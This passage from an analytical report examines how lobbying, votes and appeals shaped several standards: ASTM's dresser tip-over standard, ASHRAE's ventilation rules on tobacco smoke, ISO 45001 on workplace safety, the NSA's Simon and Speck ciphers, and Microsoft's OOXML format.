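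Commissioner Richard Trumka voted no. In a dissent on the CPSC website (2023), he argued that separate tests did not meet STURDY's requirement to simulate real use, and he predicted at least one preventable death a year. He cited a staff assessment that, with full drawers, carpet and a climbing child all at once, the new standard would protect only 10% of four-year-olds of typical weight and no six-year-olds.

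The legal question was closer than the vote was. STURDY required "tests or series of tests" that account for carpet, full drawers, open drawers and dynamic force, which can be read as allowing a separate test for each. Trumka had the stronger case on safety. By the CPSC's ratio, 60 pounds on a drawer represents a climbing child of about 37 pounds, and many four-year-olds weigh more.

The parents and consumer groups still supported the weaker text. They may have preferred a large improvement soon to a better CPSC rule that manufacturers could challenge in court. Such challenges can leave consumers without protection for years, as ISHN's *Furniture tip-over deaths and injuries spur threat of federal action* had pointed out.

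### Persuasion or the threat of law

AHFA and PAT credited the standard to an "extraordinary collaborative effort", and the committee's work did matter. The figure of 8.5 pounds of clothing per cubic foot came partly from a Kids In Danger study, and members were discussing it in 2020, before the CPSC proposed its rule. ASTM could hardly have published a usable standard in 39 days without several years of work on test methods.

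But the consumer advocates and bereaved parents were already present in 2018, when the 60-pound motion lost by more than two to one, so their presence alone can't explain why it passed in 2022. In August 2022, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Rosati, told AHFA's members that the subcommittee would abandon the whole update if STURDY failed. He reasoned that manufacturers would otherwise face two conflicting sets of tests while they waited for the CPSC to finish its rule. Even so, a committee persuaded on safety grounds would have had good reason to keep the stronger tests in the meantime.

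The final text also follows STURDY's list closely and adds little to it. This suggests that the law determined how much the committee would require, while the earlier technical work shaped how it developed those requirements.

The general threat of regulation had not been enough to win approval at ASTM. The CPSC announced its rulemaking in 2017 and asked for the heavier weight in 2019, yet members still voted no. Table saw manufacturers likewise kept up their opposition at UL when faced with a proposed federal rule. But the dresser manufacturers then faced a rule that none of their tested products could meet, and Congress offered them a way to replace it if they acted in time.

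The parents' influence was probably greatest outside ASTM. The bill's supporters hoped to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which required the backing of both parties and all the main interest groups. AHFA therefore needed the parents' support for its amendment, though the parents also couldn't get a law passed without AHFA.

### Compliance and injuries since 2023

Some sellers have ignored the new standard. In 2026 Gizoon Direct recalled six-drawer dressers that violated it (CPSC, *Gizoon Direct Recalls Six-Drawer Double Dressers Due to Risk of Serious Injury*, 2026). The agency also warned consumers to stop using a similar product sold as Jocoevol. Weaver (2026) reported a recall of thousands more dressers that October in *Thousands of dressers sold on Amazon recalled over tip-over hazard, CPSC says*.

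Recalls don't show what share of dressers comply. Under the old stability tests, half of the 61 units that CPSC staff tested in 2016 passed, as did 91% of 188 units in 2018. The 2018 sample was mostly best sellers from major retailers, so it may have missed the sellers most likely to ignore a standard.

According to AHFA's *Tip Restraint Standard Under Review*, manufacturers supplied millions of wall straps that were later recalled, and ASTM is reviewing its strap standard. The straps still matter because most families own older dressers. The CPSC estimated that Americans had 230 million units in 2021 and bought about 20.6 million a year. At that rate, units made under the new rule could make up at most about 30% of those in use by the end of 2026.

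Any effect on injuries will therefore appear slowly. It will also be hard to isolate, since injuries to children were already falling between 2012 and 2021, partly because people were replacing heavy old televisions. After December 2027, STURDY allows the CPSC to add requirements it finds reasonably necessary to protect children, which could include the combined test its staff wanted.

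## Tobacco smoke in ASHRAE's ventilation standard

Litigation made the tobacco companies' internal files public, including opponents' plans for a dispute over tobacco smoke at ASHRAE, the US society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. By September 2002, more than 7,000 documents in one online archive mentioned ASHRAE. In the ASTM case on dressers, the members' votes are public, but what the manufacturers had planned beforehand is not.

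ASHRAE's Standard 62 sets the minimum amount of outdoor air that a building must supply for each person, in cubic feet per minute (cfm). One cfm is about half a litre per second. States and cities often adopt the standard in their building codes.

Engineers traditionally based ventilation rates mainly on odour. In a 1983 chamber study, *Air quality in buildings during smoking and non-smoking occupancy*, 5 to 10 cfm of outdoor air per person satisfied 75% of visitors when nobody smoked, but the room needed many times as much when people did. Since outdoor air has to be heated or cooled, a standard that accounts for smoke makes it expensive for a building's owner to allow smoking.

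### From two rates to one

The 1981 edition followed the energy crisis, when building owners wanted to ventilate less. It required only 5 cfm per person in an office without smoking, but areas that allowed smoking needed two to five times as much air as those that did not. Philip Morris calculated that this would effectively double the cost of heating and cooling the areas with smoking, an increase owners could avoid by banning smoking.

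The edition surprised the tobacco industry, so the industry tried to stop other organisations from adopting it. In 1983 Philip Morris persuaded BOCA, an association of building officials that published a model code, to reject it. An internal memo credited a company lawyer with the win. ANSI also declined to approve the standard, for lack of consensus, after objections from the tobacco industry and from the Formaldehyde Institute, which was defending a type of foam insulation.

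ASHRAE (1989) said it revised the standard early because some users had found the two rates confusing, the formaldehyde limit had been challenged, and technology was changing. It did not mention the tobacco companies' objections. Users may really have been confused, since one ventilation system often serves several rooms.

The 1989 edition set a single rate for each type of space. Schools and homes needed 15 cfm per person and offices 20, and a note said that the rates accommodated "a moderate amount of smoking". Only smoking lounges had a special rate, 60 cfm. Evidence supported raising the old minimum of 5 cfm. In newer research, 15 cfm satisfied 80% of visitors, and army barracks with more outdoor air had had lower infection rates. But offices now needed the same ventilation whether or not they allowed smoking, so owners could no longer reduce it by banning smoking.

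The new rates also addressed smell, not disease. Repace and Lowrey had calculated in 1985 that an office with smoking would need 5,400 cfm per person to reduce the health risk to a minimal level, 270 times the rate ASHRAE chose. The committee's chair, John Janssen of the equipment maker Honeywell, wrote in ASHRAE's journal in October 1989 that ventilation alone could not effectively control the risk.

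No health organisation took part in this revision. Richard Daynard, a law professor who led a Massachusetts anti-smoking group, wrote to Janssen in 1985 and 1986 asking him to let a representative address the committee. Janssen did not reply, and later explained that everyone knew the meetings were open. He also said that tobacco was "obviously too politically powerful to balk" and that Daynard's presence would make consensus impossible. Janssen seems to have confused consensus with the absence of argument, which gave him a reason to keep an objector away.

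Daynard appealed within ASHRAE and lost. ANSI upheld his next appeal in November 1990, but reversed itself two months later after consulting ASHRAE but not him. Between the two decisions, ASHRAE had offered him a compromise in which the standard would aim to "minimize the potential for" adverse health effects instead of avoiding them. Daynard refused, but the weaker phrase was added to the standard anyway, and a later committee used it against smoking.

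### Health or comfort

ASHRAE formed a new committee in 1991. According to Persily's *The Revision of Standard 62*, the committee had to update the standard and rewrite it in mandatory language that building codes could adopt. Persily, a federal researcher, sat on the committee and later chaired it. Its first chair, Gene Tucker of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), did not believe that ventilation could ensure good air when smoke was present.

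By the end of 1994, the committee had defined acceptable indoor air as air that posed no more than a negligible risk to health and satisfied a substantial majority of the people breathing it. The dispute over smoking was largely about this definition. An engineer can meet a comfort criterion by diluting smoke until most people stop complaining. But if the criterion is health, and no health authority has identified a safe level of smoke, no practical amount of air is enough, and the standard would exclude smoking even without a clause against it.

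The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, had an engineer, Ed Fickes, on the committee. Other people with industry ties joined its subcommittees or attended on behalf of other ASHRAE committees. One of them, the industry consultant Milton Meckler, represented the committee on air conditioning in large buildings. In June 1995 that committee objected that the health definition amounted to a "medical guarantee" and would expose engineers to lawsuits. It attached a letter that a business group had written to ASHRAE's incoming president. The letter included an analysis by a tobacco industry law firm.

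The files show where that legal analysis came from, but they don't prove that Meckler's colleagues objected in order to help the industry, since engineers had their own reasons to fear being sued.

Philip Morris also planned to fund a study of comfort at moderate levels of smoking by Jim Woods, a ventilation researcher at Virginia Tech. A 1995 company presentation listed the reasons for choosing him, including his influence at ASHRAE and his work for OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, which was considering its own rule on indoor air. The presentation is good evidence of why the company wanted the study, but it doesn't show that Woods's results would have been wrong. In August 1991 a vice president of the Tobacco Institute and one of its lawyers had recommended that the institute's executive committee support research with a similar purpose. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities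 Study* quotes the stated aim of that research, which was to encourage OSHA to adopt a ventilation standard and discourage a smoking ban or a requirement for separate ventilation.

In a May 1995 letter, Representative Joe Barton accused the EPA of using Tucker to influence ASHRAE. Philip Morris's files contain drafts of a similar letter for another congressman to sign, with passages identical to Barton's, so the company was almost certainly involved in the attack on Tucker. It is unclear whether anyone sent the second letter. The EPA's inspector general found no wrongdoing but an appearance of "undue involvement". Tucker left the chair that year because his four-year term had ended. A tobacco industry law firm wrongly reported that he had stepped down because of the controversy.

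### Eight thousand comments

ASHRAE released a complete draft for public review in August 1996. Its ventilation rates were for spaces where nobody smoked. An informative appendix gave rates for spaces with smoking but warned that these rates would not make the air acceptable. The draft also made many changes unrelated to tobacco. BuildingGreen reported that the draft's new calculation methods would require slightly more outdoor air in some buildings and less in many others.

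Philip Morris regarded the draft as a de facto ban on smoking indoors. Its October 1996 plan was to build a record of procedural errors, consider going to court, and encourage comments from "independent sources" as well as from its own engineers. The company produced a 239-page briefing book for employees and potential allies, with instructions for commenting and an offer of free technical help from its consultants.

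ASHRAE received about 8,000 comments by Persily's count and nearly 9,000 by another. Persily writes that most were duplicates from organised campaigns. The company's files prove that it ran such a campaign. Its share of the comments can only be inferred, but it was probably large.

The committee had to address every comment and try to resolve the objections, even though duplicate comments add little to what a committee knows about ventilation. At five minutes each, 8,000 comments would take volunteers about 670 hours.

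The campaign was hard to see from outside. *ASHRAE Standard 62*, an article published two years later in the trade newsletter IEQ Strategies, described the tobacco industry as "strangely silent" during the review. The newsletter suspected that the industry was involved in what happened next, but had no proof.

At the end of June 1997, ASHRAE's board voted 24–0 to set the draft aside and put the 1989 edition under "continuous maintenance", which meant the committee had to revise the standard through separate amendments called addenda. Persily attributes the decision partly to the volume of comments and the age of the 1989 edition under ANSI's rules. According to IEQ Strategies, the board cited members' concerns that ASHRAE was straying beyond its expertise.

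Meckler, an industry consultant, had made the motion. Mayada Logue of Philip Morris, who addressed the board on 29 June, told colleagues that the vote was "a major victory for us" and that ten directors had asked her for more details. The files prove that the company lobbied the board, but not that the lobbying caused the decision. Logue had an interest in claiming credit, and the unanimous vote suggests that directors had other reasons too. One of those reasons was the large number of comments, some of which the company had helped to generate.

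### Removing one note

The committee's new attempt began in March 1998, when ASHRAE released five addenda for public review. One of them, 62e, deleted the note about "a moderate amount of smoking". The committee argued that health authorities now considered secondhand smoke a significant risk, so the note conflicted with the standard's purpose of minimising potential harm to health, wording that Daynard had rejected as too weak.

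By June 1999 the committee had approved 14 addenda for review, but only five had received final approval, and opponents had appealed four of those. IEQ Strategies reported that the eight appellants included people from R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris and a Canadian pub owners' association. Most of the argument was about the note. Some appellants said that deleting it would remove useful guidance. Others complained that ASHRAE was dealing with smoke piecemeal, although Philip Morris had celebrated the decision that required this approach.

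ASHRAE's board rejected the appeals and published the 1999 edition without the note. Philip Morris and Fickes then appealed to ANSI, where Philip Morris lost at both levels. ANSI had approved the deletion by November 2000 (Liegl, 2000, *ANSI Approves ASHRAE Standard*), 32 months after the first public review.

Revising the standard piece by piece let the tobacco industry concentrate on a phrase or two, as IEQ Strategies had predicted. It also helped the committee, which could defend a single deletion by citing the health evidence, whereas in 1996 it had to defend an entire rewritten standard at once.

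Some engineers without known tobacco ties also wanted to keep health out of the standard. In 1999 a committee member, Gil Avery, asked ASHRAE's whole membership to vote on a petition to bar future ventilation standards from making claims about "health, comfort, or occupant acceptability". The petitioners wanted requirements that contractors could check with ordinary instruments, and they worried that courts would otherwise decide whether a building complied. By mid-May a few hundred members had voted, about two to one in favour. IEQ Strategies noted that the tobacco industry had not specifically backed the petition but could benefit from it. In 2000 a committee set up by ASHRAE's leadership concluded that standards "should and do consider health impacts".

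### The argument for ventilation

As more cities considered smoking bans, bars, restaurants and casinos asked ASHRAE for a separate standard with ventilation rates for rooms where people smoked. *Hospitality IAQ Forum Inspires Passionate Debate* (Checket-Hanks, 2002) describes a January 2002 forum where they made their case. A pub owner said that her sales had fallen by about 22% under a local ban. A casino representative accepted that smoke was dangerous to people with significant exposure and said that employees needed a voice, but argued that some customers would smoke regardless. One engineer pointed out that homes, health care buildings and aircraft already had their own standards.

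Persily accepted part of this argument, writing that designers still had to design spaces where smoking was allowed. More ventilation is better than less in such a room.

Opponents of the proposal replied that smoke was a known carcinogen, and one of them asked how many deaths a year would be acceptable. They also feared that cities would treat a ventilation rate as a reason not to ban smoking. A restaurant association's representative gave this fear some support by saying that professional standards strongly influenced city councils. Nobody had an affordable ventilation rate that would make smoke safe, so the opponents had the better argument about what ASHRAE should endorse, regardless of how a ban affected the pub owner's sales.

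Philip Morris had helped organise the hospitality industry's effort. In 1999 it agreed to alert the national restaurant and hotel associations to opportunities to comment, and worked to create a coalition of hospitality businesses and unions on indoor air. These files are evidence of coordination between organisations, but they give no reason to doubt that individual pub owners were speaking for themselves.

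One engineer at the forum asked for a table of ventilation rates with separate columns for smoking and non-smoking rooms. ASHRAE had published such a table in 1981, and the tobacco industry had fought it. A high rate for smoking rooms had threatened the industry when most offices allowed smoking, but by 2002 it appealed to businesses facing a smoking ban.

### Separating smoke from the rest of the building

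In June 2002 ASHRAE approved addendum 62o rather than give the hospitality industry its own standard. The addendum limited the main table of ventilation rates to non-smoking spaces. Addendum 62e had accidentally left in the rates for smoking lounges, bars and casinos. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *ASHRAE Amends 62*, smoking areas had to have more ventilation and air cleaning, and ASHRAE denied six appeals against addendum 62o in early 2003. ACHR News' *Smoking Odor, Not Health, Tackled in ASHRAE 62* (2002) reported that the method for calculating the extra air was in an optional appendix and dealt only with odour.

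| Version | Office without smoking | Spaces with smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 5 cfm per person | Two to five times the non-smoking rate |
| 1989 | 20 cfm per person | Same rate as without smoking; 60 cfm in smoking lounges |
| 1999, with addendum 62e | 20 cfm per person | No rate, except in smoking lounges, bars and casinos |
| After addendum 62o | 20 cfm per person | More air than without smoking; optional method for odour |

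The board also recommended in June 2002 that the standard apply only to non-smoking spaces, with separate design guidance for spaces that allow smoking, according to *Standard 62 and smoking* (2003). Richard Hayter, who sat on the board's standards committee, said that references to the health effects of smoke were "outside the purpose of the standard" (ACHR News' *Proposed 62.1P Standard Avoids ETS Odors and Health in Nonsmoking Spaces* (2002)). The board was trying to avoid endorsing smoking and also to avoid giving its reasons for not endorsing it.

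The rules for keeping smoke out of the rest of a building took longer. ASHRAE first released the proposal, addendum 62g, in 1998, and it entered its fifth public review in March 2004, according to *Requirements on Separating Environmental Tobacco Smoke Areas Proposed by ASHRAE* in Engineered Systems. It combined air pressure, airtight construction and limits on recirculating air, but allowed openings such as doorways in some cases. ASHRAE announced that the 2007 edition of the standard, by then numbered 62.1, included requirements for separating smoking areas from the rest of the building.

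ASHRAE addressed the health question in a separate position document. In the 2005 version, it advised engineers to follow local laws and explain the limits of ventilation to their clients, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *ASHRAE Tells Engineers*. It also said that only a ban on smoking could eliminate the health risk indoors. The US Surgeon General reached much the same conclusion about ventilation in 2006, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Government Report Cites ASHRAE Position on Environmental Tobacco Smoke*.

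The group that wrote this document included Jonathan Samet, an epidemiologist, and Hoy Bohanon, an engineer, according to the roster in ASHRAE (2008). Bohanon had questioned the health risks of smoke on behalf of R.J. Reynolds in the 1990s. That work evidently did not prevent him from signing a position that the industry had resisted for two decades. He later chaired the Standard 62.1 committee when the 2016 edition extended the definition of tobacco smoke to e-cigarettes and cannabis, CleanLink reported.

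The current edition, 62.1-2025, does not ban smoking. In April 2026 a draft policy brief said that it did, and Persily moved to delete the claim, which ASHRAE's *Minutes Government Affairs Committee Spring Meeting* (2026) call "erroneous". The final brief, ASHRAE's *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* (2026), states that only indoor smoking bans control exposure effectively, and that no health authority has identified an acceptable level for non-smokers. It also argues for banning involuntary exposure to e-cigarette emissions, although researchers have not yet thoroughly studied their effects on bystanders.

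## Worker participation at ISO and encryption at ISO/IEC JTC 1

Only national bodies can vote or appeal at ISO, IEC or JTC 1, whereas Philip Morris could lobby ASHRAE's directors and appeal in its own name. A little over a quarter of the national bodies can stop a draft. Minorities of about that size or larger stopped a workplace safety standard, two ciphers from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and a Microsoft document format. The safety standard and the document format later passed after revision.

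### A standard the ILO did not want

ISO 45001 is a management-system standard, so it governs how an organisation runs its processes, not what they must achieve. An employer that follows it adopts a safety policy, looks for hazards and investigates accidents, and can pay a private auditor for a certificate. According to ISO's *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2018), the standard sets no specific criteria for safety performance. There was therefore no exposure limit or accident rate to argue about, and much of the dispute concerned who takes part in running the system.

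The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions write labour standards together. It asked ISO in 2007 not to develop a standard on occupational health and safety, and objected again in February 2013 when BSI, the British national body, proposed one. ISO's Rob Steele forwarded the objection to ISO's members with a reply, which ISHN reprinted in *International Labour Organization expresses concerns with an ISO occupational health and safety*. He argued that only the members could decide what ISO worked on, and that governments would remain free to use or ignore a voluntary standard.

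The project went ahead. In August 2013 ISO and the ILO agreed that ISO would "respect and support" the ILO's standards and that these would prevail in a conflict, according to *Brutish Standards* (2014) in Hazards, a British magazine that takes the unions' side.

Under the agreement, the ILO could only comment on drafts, not vote on them. The international union confederation ITUC and the International Organisation of Employers had the same limits. Hazards counted no more than four people from workers' organisations among the 83 experts in the drafting group.

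Britain's Trades Union Congress said that neither employers' nor workers' representatives had wanted the standard, and accused the standards bodies of developing a product to sell. BSI did have a commercial interest, since it charged £490 for a one-day introduction to the British standard that ISO 45001 would replace. The unions also had an institutional interest, because they help decide the rules at the ILO but have no vote at ISO. Whether the draft protected workers depends on its wording, not on either side's interests.

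### Two failed votes

The draft of July 2014 went badly wrong on that wording. The ILO complained that workers were "nearly invisible" in it and that their participation had become optional, at management's discretion. Hazards alleged that ISO had removed text the experts and the ILO had already agreed. In October the committee voted 29 to 17 in favour, with one abstention. That is 63%, and two more converts would have carried the draft over the two-thirds threshold. (Committees still voted on committee drafts at the time, which they no longer routinely do.)

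The 17 opponents included the United States, Germany, France, Japan and India, according to PSI, a federation of public-sector unions. Only 11 of the 29 supporters approved the draft without comments.

The ILO was still involved when experts met in Geneva in September 2015 to settle the remaining comments. Its deputy director-general, Sandra Polaski, said it had come largely to help make the text consistent with international labour standards. ISO announced in *Workplace safety standard gets expert treatment* (2015) that the issues were resolved and that publication was due in October 2016.

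The draft international standard (DIS) of ISO 45001 failed in a vote of national bodies that closed in May 2016. EUROGIP's *Negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard* (2016) reports that 71% of the 56 P-members voted yes, above the required two-thirds, but 28% of all 58 votes were negative, above the 25% limit. The percentages fit 16 negative votes, in which case the draft would have passed if two opponents had abstained. France, Germany, Italy, Australia, Canada and the United States all voted no.

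PSI (2016), which wanted the ILO to write a standard instead, had campaigned for a no vote through its member unions and welcomed the result. The national bodies had a wider range of complaints. A committee report (ISO/PC 283, 2016) lists among the main issues the clause on participation, the definition of "worker", the wording on legal compliance and the fit with ISO's environmental standard. At the June meeting the committee unanimously accepted France's proposal that the text be simple enough for small businesses. Some opponents may therefore have wanted more protection for workers, while others mainly wanted a shorter document.

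The committee rejected a proposal to publish the draft immediately as a Technical Specification and revise it into a full standard within two years, and chose a second DIS instead. A Technical Specification needed the support of only two-thirds of P-members, which the draft already had, so the majority could have published the disputed text without the minority's agreement. The committee's decision therefore gave the minority much of its influence.

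### The clauses before and after

The first DIS required employers to have a process for worker participation. PSI objected that the draft mentioned safety committees only in a note and in non-binding guidance, and that it did not recognise a worker's right to leave a dangerous situation. The table compares the wording of the first DIS (ISO, 2015) with later versions.

| Issue | First DIS | Later text |
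|---|---|---|
| Safety committees and workers' representatives | A note says participation "can include, as applicable," engaging them | The 2018 definition says consultation "includes" engaging them, "where they exist" |
| Leaving a dangerous situation | A note says ILO standards recommend that workers can leave without being penalised | The second DIS requires that workers know the arrangements for leaving imminent and serious danger |
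| Consultation | Treated as part of participation | A separate term with its own requirements |
| Who counts as a worker | Everyone, including top management | Unchanged |

ERA's *Consultation*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, gives the 2018 definition of consultation. The change from "can include" to "includes" matters because it is in a note to the definition. According to ISO's *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2016), such a note, unlike an ordinary one, can contain provisions on how to use the term. Wherever the standard requires an employer to consult workers, the definition now extends that requirement to their representatives.

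It does so only if the representatives exist. In 2024 the US committee for the standard considered whether a related clause on leadership requires a company to have a safety committee. It answered, in ASSP's *Update on ISO Management Systems Standards*, that the clause does not strictly require one, though top management has to show support for such committees. This interpretation applies only to the American edition.

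The change on dangerous situations requires the employer to inform workers about the arrangements for leaving, which implies that the employer has made some, but this is also less than a full right to leave. The broad definition of "worker" could have let a company consult only its managers and claim to have consulted workers, but the participation clause gives extra emphasis to non-managers.

At least one change did not favour the unions. The second DIS dropped a requirement to identify and control the risks of contractors' activities, according to *Changes in the requirements between ISO 45001 DIS 1 and DIS 2* by DNV GL, a company that certifies employers. The published standard again includes such a requirement.

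The unions got better wording on both of PSI's points, and the protection was stronger than in the first DIS. But they did not get a duty to set up a committee where none exists, or the standard written at the ILO that PSI had wanted.

### The final votes on ISO 45001

The law firm CMS reported that the second DIS passed in 2017 with 88% in favour and 11% against, not counting six abstentions. Germany, France and Spain voted no.

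National bodies still sent in 1,627 comments. About 120 people met in Malaysia that September and had six days to deal with them. EUROGIP's *The home stretch for ISO 45001?* (2017) describes the method. Each expert could nominate one major point. The meeting discussed it only if more than 66% voted to do so, and changed the text only if two-thirds then agreed. The secretariat put the remaining technical comments aside for the next edition. These rules protected a compromise that had taken four years, but a good objection could fail because too few people considered it important. France got several of its points accepted, including one on outsourcing.

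In the final vote of January 2018, 62 countries approved the standard (94%), four opposed it and nine abstained, according to EUROGIP's *The ISO 45001 standard will be published on 12 March 2018* (2018). DNV's *ISO 45001 Approved* gives 57 approvals, or 93%, probably because it counts only P-members. France, India, Spain and Turkey voted against the standard.

ISO 45001 came out 17 months later than ISO had announced in 2015. France then declined to adopt it as a French standard, although French companies can still buy and use the ISO version. A country that loses an ISO vote can refuse to adopt the standard as a national one, an option that members outvoted at UL or ASTM do not have.

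The next edition is under way. LRQA's *ISO 45001 revision update* gives 16 June to 8 September 2026 as the voting period for the draft international standard. DNV's *Revision ISO 45001* lists new requirements on protecting workers' health and on their return to work after injury or illness.

### What a block cipher does

JTC 1 divides its work among subcommittees, including one for AI and one for information security, called SC 27. In autumn 2014 the United States proposed that SC 27 add two ciphers, Simon and Speck, to its standard for small devices such as sensors. The NSA had designed both and published them in 2013.

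A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data in blocks of a fixed size, such as 128 bits, and anyone with the key can unscramble the data. The cipher repeats a simple scrambling step, called a round, many times. Using fewer rounds saves time and battery power but makes the cipher easier to attack. Cryptographers test a cipher by attacking versions with fewer rounds. If the full cipher has 40 rounds and the best known attack breaks a 30-round version, the security margin is the remaining ten rounds, or 25%.

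Block size also matters because, in many common uses, two identical encrypted blocks reveal something about the message. With 48-bit blocks, an eavesdropper can expect such a match after about 2^24 blocks, or 100 megabytes. With 64-bit blocks it takes about 34 gigabytes, and with 128-bit blocks it takes far more data than a sensor will ever send.

Nobody can prove that a practical block cipher is secure. Confidence comes from years of failed attacks and from a design rationale, the designers' account of what they tried, which should also explain choices such as the number of rounds. The NSA published its block ciphers Simon and Speck without a design rationale.

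### Why experts distrusted the proposal

The NSA makes and breaks codes. Standards bodies had recently dropped Dual EC, a random number generator the agency had promoted, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that it contained a backdoor. A second NSA design would have faced distrust regardless of its quality.

Distrust of a cipher's designer does not mean that the cipher is insecure. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, the cryptographer Schneier (2018) wrote that he doubted the NSA's ciphers contained a backdoor. The NSA said in its *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit them, and that more than 70 outside analyses supported its view of their security.

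The NSA's handling of the proposal made matters worse. Two of the ciphers' designers became the project's editors, so they decided how to answer objections to their own work. In the first consultation, the United States and Russia supported including the ciphers, while Germany and Norway objected. The next questionnaire omitted the question of whether to include them. When experts raised doubts about security in 2016, the editors replied that the decision to start the project had already been made.

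Most public detail about these meetings comes from experts who opposed the ciphers, and the NSA's delegates might describe the meetings differently. But the votes and written replies support the main points of the experts' accounts.

The editors did concede on block size, removing the 48-bit versions in 2016 and all versions with blocks smaller than 128 bits in 2017. This addressed a weakness, but it also removed the small versions that had made the ciphers attractive for tiny devices.

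In 2017 the NSA finally supplied a design rationale, in which it put the security margins at around 30% on average and above 25% in every case. Opponents found that the document mostly cited published research and did not explain how the designers had chosen the number of rounds. They also combined the document's own figures and got much lower margins, at most 18% for Speck and between 12.5% and 28% for every version of Simon except the smallest. The NSA replied that they had mistaken a deliberately cautious upper bound for an estimate, and it halved that number.

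At a meeting in Berlin that autumn, experts asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. The agency later said it knew of no way to exploit the ciphers, which answers most of the second question, but the project had ended by then.

### The votes that ended the project

SC 27's members voted three times on whether the draft could leave the committee stage.

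| Ballot closed | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

Another 26 countries abstained in the first ballot, more than voted yes, probably because many had no cryptographers to assess the proposal. A few well-informed national bodies therefore had more influence than they would in a vote on workplace safety, where every country has experts.

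The second ballot met the two-thirds threshold, so the committee could have declared consensus. Instead, it applied the consensus rule as intended and held off, because the unanswered questions showed that there was still sustained opposition to a substantial issue.

The NSA attributed the outcome to an "effective 75%" requirement. The committee's own threshold was two-thirds, but the next ballot would have allowed no more than 25% negative votes, and at least 32% of the votes were negative in each of the three rounds.

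When the working group met in Wuhan in April 2018, the editors joined by Skype and asked for a fourth ballot but offered no new information. Of the 16 countries present, eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. SC 27 confirmed the cancellation. The working group explained that the designers had refused members' requests for more information about the design. It added that the decision was not a statement about the ciphers' security or quality.

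Neal Ziring, an NSA technical director, told Tech Monitor that Simon and Speck were "good block ciphers with solid security." He may well be right, since the opponents had found no practical attack on the full ciphers. But the opponents' case for waiting was stronger, because manufacturers build ciphers into devices that may stay in use for decades, and the designers could easily have supplied the missing evidence unless it was secret.

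After the cancellation, Simon and Speck still entered international standards through another JTC 1 subcommittee, SC 31. It covers barcodes and radio tags, the small chips that identify goods or open doors. Later in 2018, SC 31 published both ciphers as parts of ISO/IEC 29167, its standard for protecting communication with such tags. National bodies vote in both subcommittees but send different experts, and those who follow radio tags may care more about a cipher's speed than about its designer's silence. A proposal blocked in one JTC 1 subcommittee can therefore move to another.

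### Microsoft's document format on the fast track

The dispute over Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint, shows what happens when the opponents of a draft lose their blocking minority and turn to appeals, although the dispute was not about safety.

JTC 1's fast track let certain outside organisations submit a finished standard directly as a Draft International Standard (DIS), skipping the stages in which national bodies draft and negotiate a text. Microsoft took its format to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it and submitted it to JTC 1 in December 2006. The fast track saves years when an industry has already settled on a good specification, but most countries don't examine the text until they have to vote on it.

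Members had 30 days to report conflicts with existing standards, and 20 national bodies replied. The officials in charge decided that only the national bodies could settle these issues and started the five-month ballot anyway.

*Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* reports that when the ballot closed in September 2007, the P-members had voted 17 to 15 in favour (53%), with nine abstentions. Of all the votes cast, 26% were negative, according to ISO's announcement, quoted in Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500*. The draft therefore missed both thresholds, the second narrowly. Supporters had to change some opponents' minds, because 15 negative votes require 30 positive ones and winning over every abstainer would have given them only 26.

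### A thousand issues in five days

The national bodies had submitted 3,500 comments, which covered just over 1,000 separate issues, excluding duplicates. Delegates met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 to resolve them. In five eight-hour days, they had a little over two minutes for each issue.

The delegates discussed the issues that countries had marked as priorities and decided the rest by voting on Ecma's proposed answers without discussion. They had approved this method by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions. By South Africa's count, the meeting discussed 67 of the 1,027 answers. Brazil counted 189 that the meeting had addressed in some way and 838 that it had decided by default. *OOXML Appeals* (2008), published on the website Groklaw, reproduces the appeal documents containing their complaints.

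Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. ISO (2008) announced that by 29 March, 75% of the P-members' votes were in favour and 14% of all votes were negative. It credited the changes to the text. Those changes may have persuaded some countries, but none could check the corrected text because it did not yet exist. South Africa suspected that large multinational companies had influenced national bodies, and it also wrote of block voting. Venezuela made a similar complaint about companies on both sides.

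### Four appeals

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed by the deadline in early June. They argued that the Geneva meeting had been too short and had used the wrong voting rule. They also argued that the secretariat had missed the deadline in JTC 1's rules for distributing the final text, which was one month after the meeting. Brazil added that the chair had refused to let it present a proposal, for lack of time.

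The heads of ISO and IEC recommended rejecting all four appeals. In their answers, which Groklaw also reproduces, they denied some of the appeals' factual claims. They accepted that nobody had released the final text, but called this irrelevant because countries had voted on the original draft and the changes agreed in Geneva. They also responded to the complaint that members had to analyse too much in too little time, saying that this was for the national bodies to judge and that they had done so by voting.

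That last answer reasonably defends the members' right to decide, but it is a weak response to this complaint because a country without time to study a draft cannot vote on it sensibly. Still, no rule limited the length or complexity of a fast-track document, so the appellants were objecting to the procedure itself, and only a change in the rules could have given them what they wanted.

The four countries also had trouble asking for a remedy. India wanted more time to read the final text before deciding whether to appeal, but the two chief executives did not count this as a remedy. Brazil and Venezuela wanted to cancel the vote and start again on the ordinary track. Brazil technically had no right to appeal, because it was a P-member of the subcommittee that would maintain the standard but not of JTC 1.

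None of the appeals won the required support from two-thirds of ISO and IEC management board members, according to ISO's announcement in Quality Digest. The Register's *ISO rejects Office Open XML appeal (redux)* (2008) reported the rejection in mid-August. The appeals delayed publication by about two and a half months but did not change the text.

### What the blocking minorities achieved

| Draft | Opposition in the ballot that stopped it | What the opponents got |
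|---|---|---|
| ISO 45001, 2016 | 28% of all votes | A second DIS with stronger clauses on workers' representatives and on leaving danger |
| Simon and Speck, 2018 | 36% of the votes cast | Cancellation in SC 27, then adoption by SC 31 for radio tags |
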